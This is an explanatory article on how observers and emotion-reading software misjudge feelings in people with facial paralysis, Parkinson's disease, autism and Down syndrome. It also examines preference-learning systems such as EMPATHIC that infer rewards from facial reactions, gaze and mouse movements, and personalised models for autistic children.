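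Someone with Moebius syndrome who can't turn her eyes outward has to turn her head to look at something beside her. An observer who follows only her eyes could miss what has caught her interest, though this is a prediction the experiments didn't test. Some early, small studies reported high rates of autism in people with the syndrome, which would make their reactions harder to interpret. Jenkinson, Bogart and colleagues note in *Living with Moebius syndrome*, a review for nurses, that larger studies with better measures have not found this.

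Paralysis might also affect the feeling itself. *Abnormal Emotional Processing and Emotional Experience* describes the facial feedback hypothesis, that moving the face strengthens an emotion and suppressing the movement weakens it. If that is right, people who can't smile might enjoy things a little less. The main experiment on how observers judge people with paralysis also provides some evidence against this.

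### Happy and sad stories, with and without the face

Kathleen Bogart, a psychologist who has Moebius syndrome, ran that experiment with Linda Tickle-Degnen and Nalini Ambady and published it in 2014. According to Oregon State University, people with varying degrees of facial paralysis recounted happy or sad experiences on video, and about 120 people without paralysis rated the speakers' emotions. Some observers saw only the face, some saw the face and body, some heard only the voice, and others got different combinations.

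Observers rated people with severe paralysis as less happy than people with milder paralysis in every channel and combination of channels. They also rated them as less sad. The observers therefore took severe paralysis for weaker feeling of both kinds, although people usually describe the bias as one towards seeing unhappiness. A friend who made this mistake would underestimate both how much a woman with severe paralysis enjoyed her birthday and how much she minded when someone forgot it.

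The difference the observers perceived seems not to have been real. Bogart and her colleagues note that the people with severe paralysis were, if anything, more emotional than those with mild paralysis. This surprised them because the facial feedback hypothesis suggests the reverse.

Oddly, the difference also appeared when observers heard only a voice. Oregon State University's announcement attributes the low ratings to missing facial expression and to prejudice against people with a visible disability, but these listeners couldn't see a face. Perhaps severe paralysis affects the sound of speech, since the facial nerve also moves the lips. Listeners may have taken unclear or flat-sounding speech for a lack of feeling. If so, hiding the face wouldn't remove the bias.

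The experiment compared severe with mild facial paralysis, so it can't show how much lower either group was rated than people without paralysis would be.

### What voice and gesture can make up for

Observers in the same research rated people who used their voice and body more to compensate for facial paralysis as happier and more sociable than those who did so less. Bogart reports in The Conversation's *Facial expressions are key to first impressions* that this held regardless of how severe the paralysis was. But compensatory expression doesn't seem to remove the effect of severity, since people with severe paralysis were still rated as less happy overall.

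Bogart and her colleagues interpret the ratings for happiness, and possibly those for sadness, as holistic, meaning that observers merged face, voice and body into a single impression. On this view, a still face changes how people hear the person's voice. That would explain why the friend with the scarf finds it hard to ignore the face, even if he knows that it can't move.

However, nobody told the people on film how much to gesture. Those who used their voices and hands most may also have been more outgoing, or may really have been happier while they talked, so observers who rated them as more sociable could have been right. To isolate the effect of compensatory expression, researchers would have to vary how much of it the same person uses.

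In *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport* (2015), Michael and colleagues tested a programme that encouraged teenagers with Moebius syndrome to use gesture and other alternatives to facial expression. Independent coders saw more gesture and better rapport in conversations after the training. Participants without the syndrome also gestured more, so it is unclear how much the training itself achieved. The trained teenagers did not report feeling more socially competent or less anxious, and the researchers suggest they may not have noticed the change in their own behaviour.

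Adults with Moebius syndrome often work out their own ways to show what they feel without facial expressions. In the focus group study *Social interaction experiences of adults with Moebius Syndrome* (2012), the 12 participants with the syndrome described using tone of voice, gesture and humour. Unlike tone of voice and gesture, humour depends on words. If a woman says drily that she is "visibly thrilled" with her present, her friend learns what she feels and is also warned not to judge by her face.

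How well these alternatives work depends partly on how people read emotion. Some psychologists think that observers understand an expression by slightly copying it with their own faces. If so, a paralysed face would give them nothing to copy. Estill and Bogart (2017), in *Emotion Recognition, Mimicry and Reactions to Facial Paralysis*, recorded observers' facial muscles and found that they could recognise emotion without copying it and without seeing a normally expressive face. Copying may still help. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026), in *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, studied people with facial palsy and argued that the systems for moving one's own face contribute to recognising emotion in other faces.

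### Paralysis from birth and paralysis acquired later

People with Moebius syndrome are born with facial paralysis, so they learn from the start to express themselves in other ways, and their families learn to understand them. Someone who develops paralysis at 45 has been smiling for decades and may keep relying on a smile that other people can no longer see.

In a 2012 experiment, Bogart, Tickle-Degnen and Ambady compared people with Moebius syndrome to people who had acquired facial paralysis. According to Jenkinson and colleagues' summary, those with Moebius syndrome used more compensatory expression. Tufts Now's *Means of Expression* (2012), a profile of Bogart, lists vocal inflection, gestures, head movement and laughter among the ways people born with the condition express themselves. Those who lose facial movement later often feel that other people no longer recognise their true self.

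The same still face therefore calls for different expression models, depending on when the paralysis began. If a man was born with facial paralysis, a flat voice may be real evidence that he isn't pleased, because he normally expresses pleasure through his voice. A flat voice is weaker evidence when the paralysis is recent, because the man may never have needed to express much through his voice.

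In 2020, Bogart published a survey of 112 adults with congenital facial paralysis and 434 with acquired facial paralysis, from 37 countries. Oregon State University calls it the largest psychological study of people with facial paralysis to date. Bogart tested whether people who could move their faces in childhood would have a better emotional foundation, or whether people born with paralysis would do better because they had adapted early. The results favoured the second idea. People with acquired paralysis reported more depression and anxiety than those with congenital paralysis, and more difficulty with emotional clarity, the ability to identify and understand one's own emotions.

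Emotional clarity is close to the opposite of alexithymia. If people who acquire facial paralysis are less clear about their feelings, their self-reports may be less reliable than one would expect from a problem in the nerve. The survey doesn't show that paralysis caused the lower clarity. The acquired group was also more depressed, and depression often accompanies high scores on alexithymia questionnaires. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need a moving face to learn what they feel, because then people born with paralysis should have struggled most.

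The two groups differed in diagnosis as well as in when the paralysis began. Most of the congenital group had Moebius syndrome, while most of the acquired group had Bell's palsy or acoustic neuroma. Participants were mostly white women. Bogart recruited participants through patient organisations and social media, which may attract people who are having difficulties.

People born with facial palsy don't always adapt well early in life. Jenkinson and colleagues describe interviews with adults born with the condition, some of whom felt unknown and misunderstood. As small children, they hadn't been able to exchange expressions with other people in the usual way. Those who later formed relationships with shared non-verbal signals came to feel recognised. A particular tilt of the head, for example, would work very well between two people who both knew what it meant, though not with strangers.

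### Do people with Moebius syndrome feel as unhappy as they look?

People with paralysed faces may not be less happy than others, even if observers think they are. In *Living with Moebius Syndrome*, Bogart and Matsumoto (2010) surveyed 37 adults with the syndrome over the internet, along with 37 people of similar age and the same gender who had no facial movement disorder. The people with Moebius syndrome did not differ significantly from the comparison group or from published norms in anxiety, depression or satisfaction with life. They did report lower social competence. The degree of their facial impairment was not significantly related to how well adjusted they were.

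The survey and the 2014 ratings don't together show that observers mistook contented people for unhappy ones. The two studies involved different samples, and the people filmed for the ratings had various kinds of facial paralysis. Observers rated how happy or sad someone seemed while telling a story, whereas survey respondents answered questions about their lives in general. A person can be satisfied with life and still feel miserable about an event they are describing, such as a funeral.

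People with facial movement disorders often strike others as unhappy or depressed, but on average the people in this survey were not measurably either. An observer who took a still face as a sign of a bad life would have been wrong about many of them. To measure this error properly, researchers would need to film people, ask them how satisfied they are with their lives, and have observers guess their answers from the film.

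With 37 people in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so it could have missed a moderate difference in depression. Bogart and Matsumoto recruited participants through the Moebius Syndrome Foundation's newsletter and website, whose readers may have more support than other people with the syndrome. But earlier studies had often recruited through clinics, which are more likely to see people with problems, so the foundation's readers may still be the more typical group.

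Bogart's larger survey had less positive results. According to Jenkinson and colleagues, both the congenital and the acquired group had higher levels of anxiety and depression than the general public. The survey included three times as many people born with paralysis as the 2010 study, so Bogart could detect smaller differences. Results for children are also mixed. *A Systematic Review of the Psychosocial Adjustment of Children and Adolescents* found only five eligible studies, all of children with Moebius syndrome. Social difficulties were common, but in one study the children reported less depression than the general population.

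In the 2020 survey, stigma was the strongest predictor of anxiety and depression. Bogart regards this as a social problem that society could act on. The survey can't show whether stigma causes the distress, because someone who is already depressed may notice or remember more slights. But if stigma causes much of it, observers' mistakes partly create what they think they see. People assume that a man with a still face is unfriendly and leave him alone, and after years of this he may well be unhappy.

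Newswise attributes the lower social competence in the 2010 survey to other people's misinterpretations. This is plausible but untested. Competence in conversation depends on both people, so a questionnaire filled in by only one of them can't show which of them is having difficulty.

### Training the observers

An alternative to teaching people with facial paralysis to gesture more is to teach others to pay attention to their body and voice. Bogart and Tickle-Degnen tried this first. They told some observers about facial paralysis and advised them to rely on these cues, and also gave some of these observers feedback on their answers. Both trained groups showed less negative bias than untrained observers, and feedback made no significant difference.

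Zhang, Bogart and colleagues ran a larger trial online, reported in *Web-based sensitivity training for interacting with facial paralysis* (2022). They recruited 609 adults and kept 466 after exclusions for reasons such as not finishing or failing attention checks. Everyone read a short description of Moebius syndrome. The trained group then received advice not to rely on the face, imagined going on a date without being able to use facial expressions, and practised identifying six emotions from pictures of an actress's body. The untrained group imagined using their faces on the date and practised with pictures of her face.

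Next, both groups watched six clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a man and a woman with Moebius syndrome described events that had made them happy, sad or angry. After each clip, the observers chose one of six emotions, rated its intensity on a five-point scale, and said how much they had relied on the face, body, voice and words. Finally, they watched the same man, or another man with the syndrome, talk for two and a half minutes about meeting and marrying his wife, and answered seven questions about what he said.

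The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Result | Size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the face | Lower after training | 0.44 | < .001 |
| Reliance on the body | Higher after training | 0.30 | .001 |
| Reliance on the voice | No significant difference | 0.18 | .055 |
| Reliance on words | No significant difference | 0.04 | .691 |
| Perceived intensity of emotion | Higher after training | 0.32 | < .001 |
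| Correct emotion, all clips | No significant difference | 0.09 | .343 |
| Correct emotion, sad clips | Lower after training | 0.25 | .009 |
| Memory for what he said | No significant difference | 0.01 | .911 |

The training changed where people looked and how much feeling they saw, but they were no better at telling which feeling it was.

Training can correct a general tendency to underrate someone's pleasure without helping an observer tell what that person likes. Suppose a woman with a still face opens ten presents and likes five of them. Before training, her friend rates her pleasure at 2 out of 10 every time. Afterwards, he rates it at 5 every time. His average is now much fairer to her, and he will probably be warmer company, but he still can't tell which presents she liked. To do that, he would have to give higher ratings to those presents than to the others, and a general correction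 raises all the ratings together.

A fairer average still matters to an employer deciding whether a candidate is interested in the job, or to a doctor deciding whether a patient is depressed. But nobody knows whether the new average in the trial was fairer, because Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the two people on film how intense their feelings had been. They acknowledge that the training may have introduced a new bias towards seeing strong emotion. The increase in perceived intensity did not depend on whether observers had identified the emotion correctly, so some of them became more convinced of a feeling that the person didn't have.

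An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy didn't improve. Observers who relied more on the words were more accurate (a correlation of 0.45), and those who relied more on the face were less accurate (−0.31). Those who relied more on the body and voice perceived more intense emotion. The training got people to attend to the body but not to the words, so it may have only shifted their attention from the face to cues about how strongly someone feels. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training included no practice in listening. They also propose hiding the face altogether, which they expect would make observers more accurate with people who have facial paralysis and less accurate with everyone else.

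The researchers also suggest that the untrained group had already reached a ceiling, since observers in both groups were right 50–60% of the time, against about 17% for guessing. This explanation is less convincing because at least four in ten answers were still wrong.

The lower accuracy for sadness may mean that training weakened a bias towards seeing paralysed faces as sad. Untrained observers with this bias would label the sad clips correctly even if they didn't recognise the emotion, so reducing the bias would lower their accuracy for sadness. But it should also have improved their recognition of happiness, which did not improve significantly (p = .552). The trial used films of only two people and scored only correct answers, without Wagner's correction for answers that observers overuse, so it provides little evidence for this explanation or against it.

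### When half the face moves

Partial paralysis can be more misleading than a completely still face, because people try to interpret the movement that remains. With paralysis on one side, a broad smile may lift only one corner of the mouth and look like a smirk. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* cites work in which people attributed negative emotion to patients with facial palsy even when the patients were smiling. *Association of Facial Paralysis With Perceptions of Personality and Physical Traits* cites eye-tracking research in which mouth asymmetry disturbed observers' usual way of looking at a face more than anything else did.

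Helwig, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Facial Health Predicts Psychological First Impressions*, asked 550 people at the Minnesota State Fair for their first impressions of 61 patients with one-sided facial paralysis. None of the raters reported having three or more drinks that day. Most rated three or four patients, giving their gut reaction to a video of each one going from a neutral face to a full smile on request. The videos lasted three to five seconds. Clinicians had scored each patient's facial function from 0 to 100.

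Patients with better facial function seemed more competent and warmer, but not more dominant. Patients who scored 50 points higher for function were rated about 1.6 points higher for competence and 1.9 for warmth, on scales from roughly −15 to 15. These effects are modest, but the comparison held perceived attractiveness constant. If paralysis also makes people look less attractive to strangers, as seems likely, this adjustment hides part of its effect on the ratings.

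All the patients were smiling because a clinician had asked them to, yet the fairgoers saw more warmth in some than in others. They were treating how well a nerve worked as information about character. Misjudging a lasting trait goes further than misjudging one reaction, because someone who decides that a woman is cold may also expect her not to want company and stop inviting her.

The study also bears on whether people react to how a face looks or to how it moves. Researchers use the term facial difference for a face whose form or movement differs visibly from most, including faces with scars, cleft lips or paralysis. Helwig and colleagues split the clinicians' score into three parts: the face at rest, its voluntary movement, and its freedom from synkinesis, which is involuntary movement of one muscle when the person moves another. When the model included all three, only voluntary movement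 predicted competence and warmth, although many people assume that the trouble with facial difference is appearance. Again, the adjustment for attractiveness may have absorbed some of the effect of the resting face.

Synkinesis may do more harm in conversation than in a clip of a single smile. About 20–30% of people with facial palsy don't recover fully and are left with synkinesis. When such a person blinks, the corner of her mouth may twitch, and the person she is talking to could mistake this for amusement at what he has just said, even though no feeling caused the twitch.

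Cosmetic injections of botulinum toxin temporarily weaken selected muscles. They allow a cleaner experiment than illness does, because the same person can be filmed with and without the paralysis. *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health* (2026) describes a study in which people with treated foreheads and brows tried to express various emotions. At the peak of the effect, observers had more trouble recognising anger and surprise, but recognised joy and neutral faces as well as before. Which emotions become harder to recognise evidently depends on which muscles are weakened. An observer could keep recognising such a person's pleasure for months while missing most of her annoyance, and wrongly conclude that she had become easier to please.

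### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease also makes the face less expressive, but it does so by impairing the brain's control of movement rather than the facial nerve. It usually starts late in life and often affects the voice and body too, which leaves people with fewer ways to compensate. Even experienced observers seem to misjudge them. Bogart describes research by Tickle-Degnen and Kathleen Lyons in which clinicians with expertise in facial movement disorders formed negative impressions of people with reduced facial movement. The Conversation adds that this bias could affect how clinicians judge depression and pain.

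But Parkinson's disease can also keep some facial muscles active. *Objectifying Facial Expressivity Assessment of Parkinson's Patients*, a small preliminary study, recorded patients and healthy people while they watched disgusting and neutral film clips. During the disgusting clips, the patients' faces were less active than those of the healthy people. During the neutral clips, overall activity was similar, but some of the patients' muscles stayed active. All the patient groups tended to keep their brows lowered and their lips parted. One group also kept its cheeks raised, and another kept its nose wrinkled.

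Lowered brows, raised cheeks and a wrinkled nose are three of the four movements the researchers used to define an expression of disgust. No group held all of them, but a patient could look faintly disgusted for no reason and then hardly react to something revolting. At dinner, his wife might see his wrinkled nose and conclude that he dislikes the soup, and a program that scores facial movements one by one might give the same result. She could check by looking at whether his nose is already wrinkled before the soup arrives.

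## A program that learned rewards from facial reactions

A program can learn what facial movements mean from examples, as long as somebody already knows what the people on film wanted. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) paid viewers more when a simulated taxi did well, so that they could assume every viewer wanted it to do well. They then trained a program to recognise good and bad events from the viewers' faces. EMPATHIC is an early and small preference learner, but its design is simple enough that we can roughly predict what it would do with a face unlike those it learned from.

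### Paying people to care about a taxi

The taxi was a yellow bus on an eight-by-eight grid. It gained $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched three sessions each. They started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a bus for each session and exchanged their final chips for a gift card. They also chose their bus each time, which affected only how it looked, but Cui and colleagues hoped the choice would make people care more about the result.

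The researchers programmed the bus to drive badly. After reaching each object, it headed at random for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it sometimes changed course on the way. Viewers therefore saw many good and bad events. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions "for research purposes", but not that a program would learn from them.

Earlier programs had learned from people who were deliberately teaching them. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, train a program to play a Mario video game. The visitors pressed keys to reward or punish its moves while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers later built a model that predicted the key presses from the faces. It was more accurate for visitors who had been told that their expressions would count, because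 they tended to exaggerate. In a simulation, a program could learn the game from the predicted key presses alone.

A man who can pose a clear smile but looks blank when pleased might teach Li and colleagues' program well but EMPATHIC poorly.

### From a face to a ranking

EMPATHIC used OpenFace, an existing face-tracking toolkit, to measure the viewer's head position and individual facial movements 30 times a second. The researchers also calculated how quickly the head moved back and forth, to detect nods and shakes. A neural network used the measurements from a short period after each event to estimate the probability that the bus had just gained $6, lost $1 or lost $5. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could try it on other tasks.

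The network predicts the value of an event directly from the viewer's reaction, without first identifying an emotion. It learns the connection from real viewers rather than from popular beliefs about faces, which turned out to be useful. When two of the researchers marked the gestures in the recordings by hand, they found that a large share were smiles, but that smiling had little to do with whether the event was good or bad. Frowns were more common after bad events and nods after good ones, typically about a second and a half later. Several earlier programs had treated every smile as approval, which would have worked poorly even for these viewers.

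The program still had to work out which object was worth what. With three objects and three values, there are six possible rankings, and it began by treating them as equally likely. It then applied a version of Bayes' rule after each event:

P(ranking | event, reaction) ∝ P(event | reaction, ranking) × P(ranking)

Suppose the bus hits a roadblock and the network estimates, from the viewer's face, a 20% chance that the bus gained $6, a 50% chance that it lost $1 and a 30% chance that it lost $5. In two of the six rankings, roadblocks cost $1, so the program multiplies their probabilities by 0.5. It multiplies the others by 0.2 if roadblocks gain $6 or by 0.3 if they cost $5, then rescales all six probabilities to add up to one. At the end of the session, it chooses the most probable ranking.

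### How well the researchers and the program read the viewers

Before building the network, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched part of a session from each of the 17 viewers, next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were. They then used the viewer's reactions to rank the three objects.

The researchers scored these rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of objects is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 on average for guessing. The six researchers' averages ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.21. In a ranking of three objects, 0.21 means getting about 60% of the pairs right, and 0.57 means about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the best of the six did reliably better than chance after correction for the number of tests. The faces evidently contained some information, but most of the six couldn't make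 much use of it.

The trained program also ranked the objects better than chance in sessions kept out of its training (p = .0024). Its accuracy varied between viewers, and with a few exceptions, the ones it read badly were those the researchers had also found difficult. These people may have reacted very little, reacted in an unusual way, or not cared much about a few dollars. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

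The test was also easier than reading a stranger, because the program had trained on other sessions from the same 17 people.

### Ten new viewers and a sorting robot

Cui and colleagues then tested the program live on ten people who weren't in its training data. Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, they recruited friends and ran the test at home. The bus now acted on the program's current estimate, so a misread face could send it towards the wrong object. The bus finished nine of the ten sessions with a positive score. In seven sessions, the program ended up giving the most probability to a ranking that led to the best driving, but it gave such rankings a high probability in only three.

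A bus that heads for passengers can earn money even if the program ranks roadblocks and parked cars in the wrong order. The program could easily make that mistake, because viewers made similar gestures after losing $1 and losing $5. In a separate analysis of recorded reactions, the researchers started the program with various incorrect probabilities for the possible rankings. The hardest error to correct was a 90% probability on the ranking that swapped those two objects. EMPATHIC was better at learning what viewers disliked than how much they disliked it.

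The friends were also unpaid, so they may not have wanted the bus to earn money. If one of them enjoyed watching it crash, the program could have read his face correctly and still scored low. Cui and colleagues suspect that the lack of payment made their results worse.

For the last test, 14 of the original viewers watched a robot arm move objects into a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can and lost $1 for anything else. The researchers adapted the network, which had been trained only on the taxi, to score how positive the viewers' reactions were to each of eight recorded movements, then averaged the scores across viewers. The order of the average scores agreed fairly well with the order of the money earned (tau = 0.70, p = .034).

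Averaging across people helped because everyone had the same reason to want cans in the bin, so one person's unusual reactions had little effect. A robot learning what one particular person wants can't average across people in this way. If other people's reactions outweigh hers, the robot may serve the group well but get her preferences wrong.

Cui and colleagues warn that "any particular learned model may work better for some populations over others", depending on who is in the training data. Their viewers were mostly computer science students, aged 18 to 28. They suggest training a separate model for each user, which "may also guard against negative effects of potential dataset bias", but they didn't compare personal models with the shared one.

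### Learning from voices, gaze and mouse movements

Later studies have used other kinds of reaction. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, found that including people's nonverbal behaviour improved predictions of which game-playing agents' behaviours they preferred. *REACT* (2024) provides two sets of recordings of people reacting to robots and reports preliminary evidence that reactions depend on what happened earlier in the interaction. A person may barely react to a robot's fifth mistake because she has come to expect it, and a program that analyses each moment separately could infer that she no longer minds.

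Programs that learn from voices as well as faces could help people whose faces move little. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) explores tone of voice as feedback and notes that most earlier work with spoken feedback used only the words.

Some systems still use a fixed rule to turn emotions into rewards. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), a chatbot receives a reward of +1 if its reply leads to a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. A simulated user supplies the emotions as labels, so no faces can be misread during training. If the emotions were read from a real user's face, any mistake would carry over into the reward. For example, a reply that pleased someone who looked neutral would receive 0.

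*Sympatheia* (Dindar, 2026) takes a more flexible approach to emotion, though its system adjusts a voice assistant's replies and doesn't learn preferences. The system infers the user's emotion from speech, but it can also take an estimate from a camera, body sensors or a text description, or a setting from a user interface. Dindar includes these other sources because everyday speech often gives weak or ambiguous signs of emotion. This could suit a woman whose face and voice show little emotion, if the interface let her state how she felt.

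Other researchers avoid outward expression. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a program learned from the electrical brain activity that occurs when a person notices a mistake, using a separate decoder for each of 12 people. The program learned faster with signals from nearly all of them, including some whose signals the decoder read only moderately well. Brain recordings wouldn't depend on whether a person's face can move, but few people would wear electrodes for everyday choices such as picking a film.

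A webcam and a mouse are more practical. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,336 questions that 59 online workers asked language models. About ten times a second, their website recorded each worker's mouse position and estimated where on the screen the worker was looking. In 695 cases, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

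The researchers trained models to predict these choices. The main clues were how long people spent on an answer and how far they read, since people tended to finish answers they liked. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another language model scored the small models' replies from 1 to 10 before and after the training.

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly | Average gain in reply score |
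|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse movements | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse movements | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

Guessing would predict 50% of the choices correctly, so 64% is a modest result, but it is clearly better than using text alone. The quality of replies improved most with mouse movements and no gaze data. Chang and colleagues suspect that webcam gaze added noise, which especially harmed longer replies. Mouse movements worked best for long answers, where people had to scroll to keep reading.

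Training on mouse movements worked better than training on what people said they preferred. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to the training method. The predictions from mouse movements came with a degree of confidence, which the stated choices lacked, so the training could give more weight to the clearest cases. The result therefore doesn't show that mouse movements reveal people's preferences better than their words do.

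Some workers read steadily to the end, some turned back partway and some barely read the answers. Adding labels for the five most active workers didn't improve the predictions, but this was a crude way to account for individual reading habits. The quality checks may also have excluded some unusual readers. To set up the eye tracker, workers had to keep their head inside a box on the screen and reach 70% accuracy. Someone with Moebius syndrome who turns her head to look sideways might fail this check, and then the researchers wouldn't find out how the system handled her.

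### Measuring a face and interpreting it

Face-reading software can mismeasure a face or misinterpret it. *AI Tool Enables Automated Evaluation of Facial Palsy*, from the American Society of Plastic Surgeons, describes a clear failure of measurement. The software, 3D-FAN, marks 68 points on a face, but its developers had trained it on people with normal facial movement. In videos of patients with facial palsy, it tended to miss the asymmetry, even when they smiled, and failed to recognise closed eyes.

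Takeichiro Kimura and colleagues corrected the points by hand in 1,181 images of 196 patients and trained the software on the corrected images. Its errors fell substantially in every part of the face, but such errors may be hard to eliminate. *Using Eye Aspect Ratio to Enhance Fast and Objective Assessment* reports that a different model trained on patients' faces was better than existing ones but still located the eye region incorrectly 17.1% of the time.

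Any such errors in EMPATHIC's face tracker would affect the rewards it learned. The researchers had tried training a network directly on the video images instead, but this failed, perhaps because they had too little data.

Even with a more accurate tracker, a program would still have to work out what the movements mean. For *A novel facial emotion recognition method for stress inference*, Xu, Yan and colleagues photographed 45 patients with facial nerve paralysis expressing six basic emotions. A model trained on healthy people's faces recognised only 23.89% of the emotions, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. Training on both healthy people and patients raised accuracy to 66.58%. Training on patients alone gave about 47%, so adding the healthy faces helped. According to *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy*, the combined model's accuracy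 was 72% for mild paralysis and 62% for severe paralysis.

Partly paralysed faces evidently still carry a good deal of information that software trained on typical faces misses. The improvement can't show how much of the problem lay in measuring the faces and how much in interpreting them, because the model learned to do both at once, directly from the images.

Retraining on other patients helps only if the face moves. Suppose a woman with complete facial paralysis watches the bus without moving her head, and the tracker measures her face perfectly. The network would give roughly the same estimate after every event, for example a 30% chance that the bus gained $6, a 40% chance that it lost $1 and a 30% chance that it lost $5. If the bus has picked up ten passengers and hit six roadblocks and six cars, the program's estimate of the probability that passengers cost her $1 rises from 33% to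 about 61%, because passengers were the most common event. The network's estimates and the event counts are invented, but the 61% follows from how EMPATHIC combines estimates. She could prevent this mistake by nodding, if the network had learned to give enough weight to nods.

### Tests on autistic children and people with Down syndrome

In *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism*, Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues (2020) tested commercial emotion classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Sighthound on 21 autistic children. The children played a phone game in which they acted out faces or emojis for a parent to guess. Two people labelled the emotion in still images from videos of the children, and the researchers kept 2,602 images on which the two agreed.

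| Emotion, according to both people | Images | Correct, worst to best program |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,393 | 49–65% |
| Happy | 864 | 63–82% |
| Surprised | 165 | 48–57% |
| Sad | 60 | 17–33% |
| Disgusted | 69 | 0–14% |
| Angry | 51 | 6–12% |

(Google's software had no label for neutral or disgusted faces.)

A preference learner that used these programs would have detected many smiles but missed most signs of anger and disgust. It could have inferred that a child liked nearly everything, or at least disliked very little. The programs' results also differed from one another much more than the two people's did.

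Kalantarian and colleagues had no comparison group, so their experiment doesn't show that the software was worse with autistic children than with others. Few children appear in the face collections that developers typically use for training, so the software might have struggled with any child. The tests are also from 2020, and current programs may do better.

Another weakness is that the correct answers came from two observers, not from the children. If both observers misread a smile in the same way, software that made the same mistake would have counted as correct. The researchers discarded 718 images because the observers disagreed, and those probably included many of the hardest faces to read.

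More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* says that models trained on non-autistic people work less well for autistic people, and that faces alone are often not enough. To recognize emotions in autistic children, it combines facial expressions with bodily signals.

Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested two commercial programs on 200 images of people with Down syndrome, a genetic condition that affects facial features, and 200 images of other people. The test covered gender and age, not emotion. Both programs identified the gender of males with Down syndrome correctly in 85% of images, compared with 94% and 97% for other males. They also mistook adults with Down syndrome for children more often than they did other adults.

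About 5% of the guesses about males with Down syndrome were wrong even though the program was at least 99% confident. A preference learner that guards against errors by ignoring low-confidence readings would still learn from faces that the software misreads with high confidence. However, the syndrome may not explain all of the difference in results between the two sets of images, because one set came mainly from web searches and stock photographs and the other from a collection of famous people.

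### What developers assume about their users

No published study appears to have tested a reaction-based preference learner on autistic people, people with alexithymia or people with facial paralysis as groups. The closest are tests of facial software, but they measured whether a program could locate parts of a face or name an emotion, not whether it learned what the person wanted. Some of EMPATHIC's 17 viewers may have belonged to one of these groups. If one person in ten has marked alexithymia, you would expect one or two of the viewers to have it, but Cui and colleagues report only their age, gender and experience with technology.

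EMPATHIC's taxi task would be a good way to run the missing test, which would compare how well the program ranks the objects for autistic and non-autistic viewers. The payments give everyone the same reason to want passengers, though researchers would need to check that both groups cared about the money. They couldn't use the results to predict how the program would handle reactions to a party or a compliment.

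Developers' assumptions may help explain why nobody has done this. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Naba Rizvi and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States who research, design or build human-like AI, such as chatbots and robots. Twelve had not considered the specific needs of neurodivergent users, who include autistic people and people with ADHD. One, who had adapted a chatbot for colour-blind people, said of neurodivergent users that "it's not something I consider".

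Others made unchecked guesses. One said that neurodivergent people need a robot to motivate them, and another expected them to find the current system very friendly because it tolerates spelling mistakes. Several designers treated emotional expression as part of what makes a machine seem human. A developer who thinks this way might not question a program that expects the same expressions from its users. The interviews don't show how common these views are among people who build preference learners, since only 16 people took part and they worked on many kinds of system.

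Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, found a similar gap in a review of studies on how autistic people interact with robots. Most of the studies had not involved autistic people in the design, and nearly a fifth had not included their perspectives at any stage. One of the 16 developers, who had designed for neurodivergent people, remembered them being unusually grateful that anyone was designing for them at all.

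## Learning one person's own signals

EMPATHIC suggests training a separate model for each user but doesn't test this. Researchers working on therapy robots had already tried it with autistic children, and carers of people with little or no speech do something similar on paper. Both are attempts at calibration, which means fitting an expression model to one person using independent evidence of what they feel or want. A program that sees only a woman's face can learn which expressions she often makes, but not which ones mean she is pleased. The independent evidence might come from an expert who watches her, a carer who knows her, an event whose effect on her is already clear, or her own choices.

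### A therapy robot with a layer for each child

Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, used recordings of 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia. Each child spent about 25 minutes with a therapist and NAO, a small humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. The robot acted out emotions, and the children practised recognising and imitating them. Cameras and microphones recorded the children's faces, bodies and voices, and a wristband measured heart rate, skin conductance and temperature. Some children refused the wristband or turned away from the camera, so at least one kind of data was missing 48% of the time.

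The researchers first trained one neural network on all the children. They then copied its later layers for each country, for the boys and the girls separately within each country, and for each child, and adjusted every copy using data from the children it covered. All the children shared the early layers, which combined the measurements. A boy's own layers could adapt to his way of moving while using what the network had learned from the other 34 children. This sharing was needed because one session provides very little data for training a neural network.

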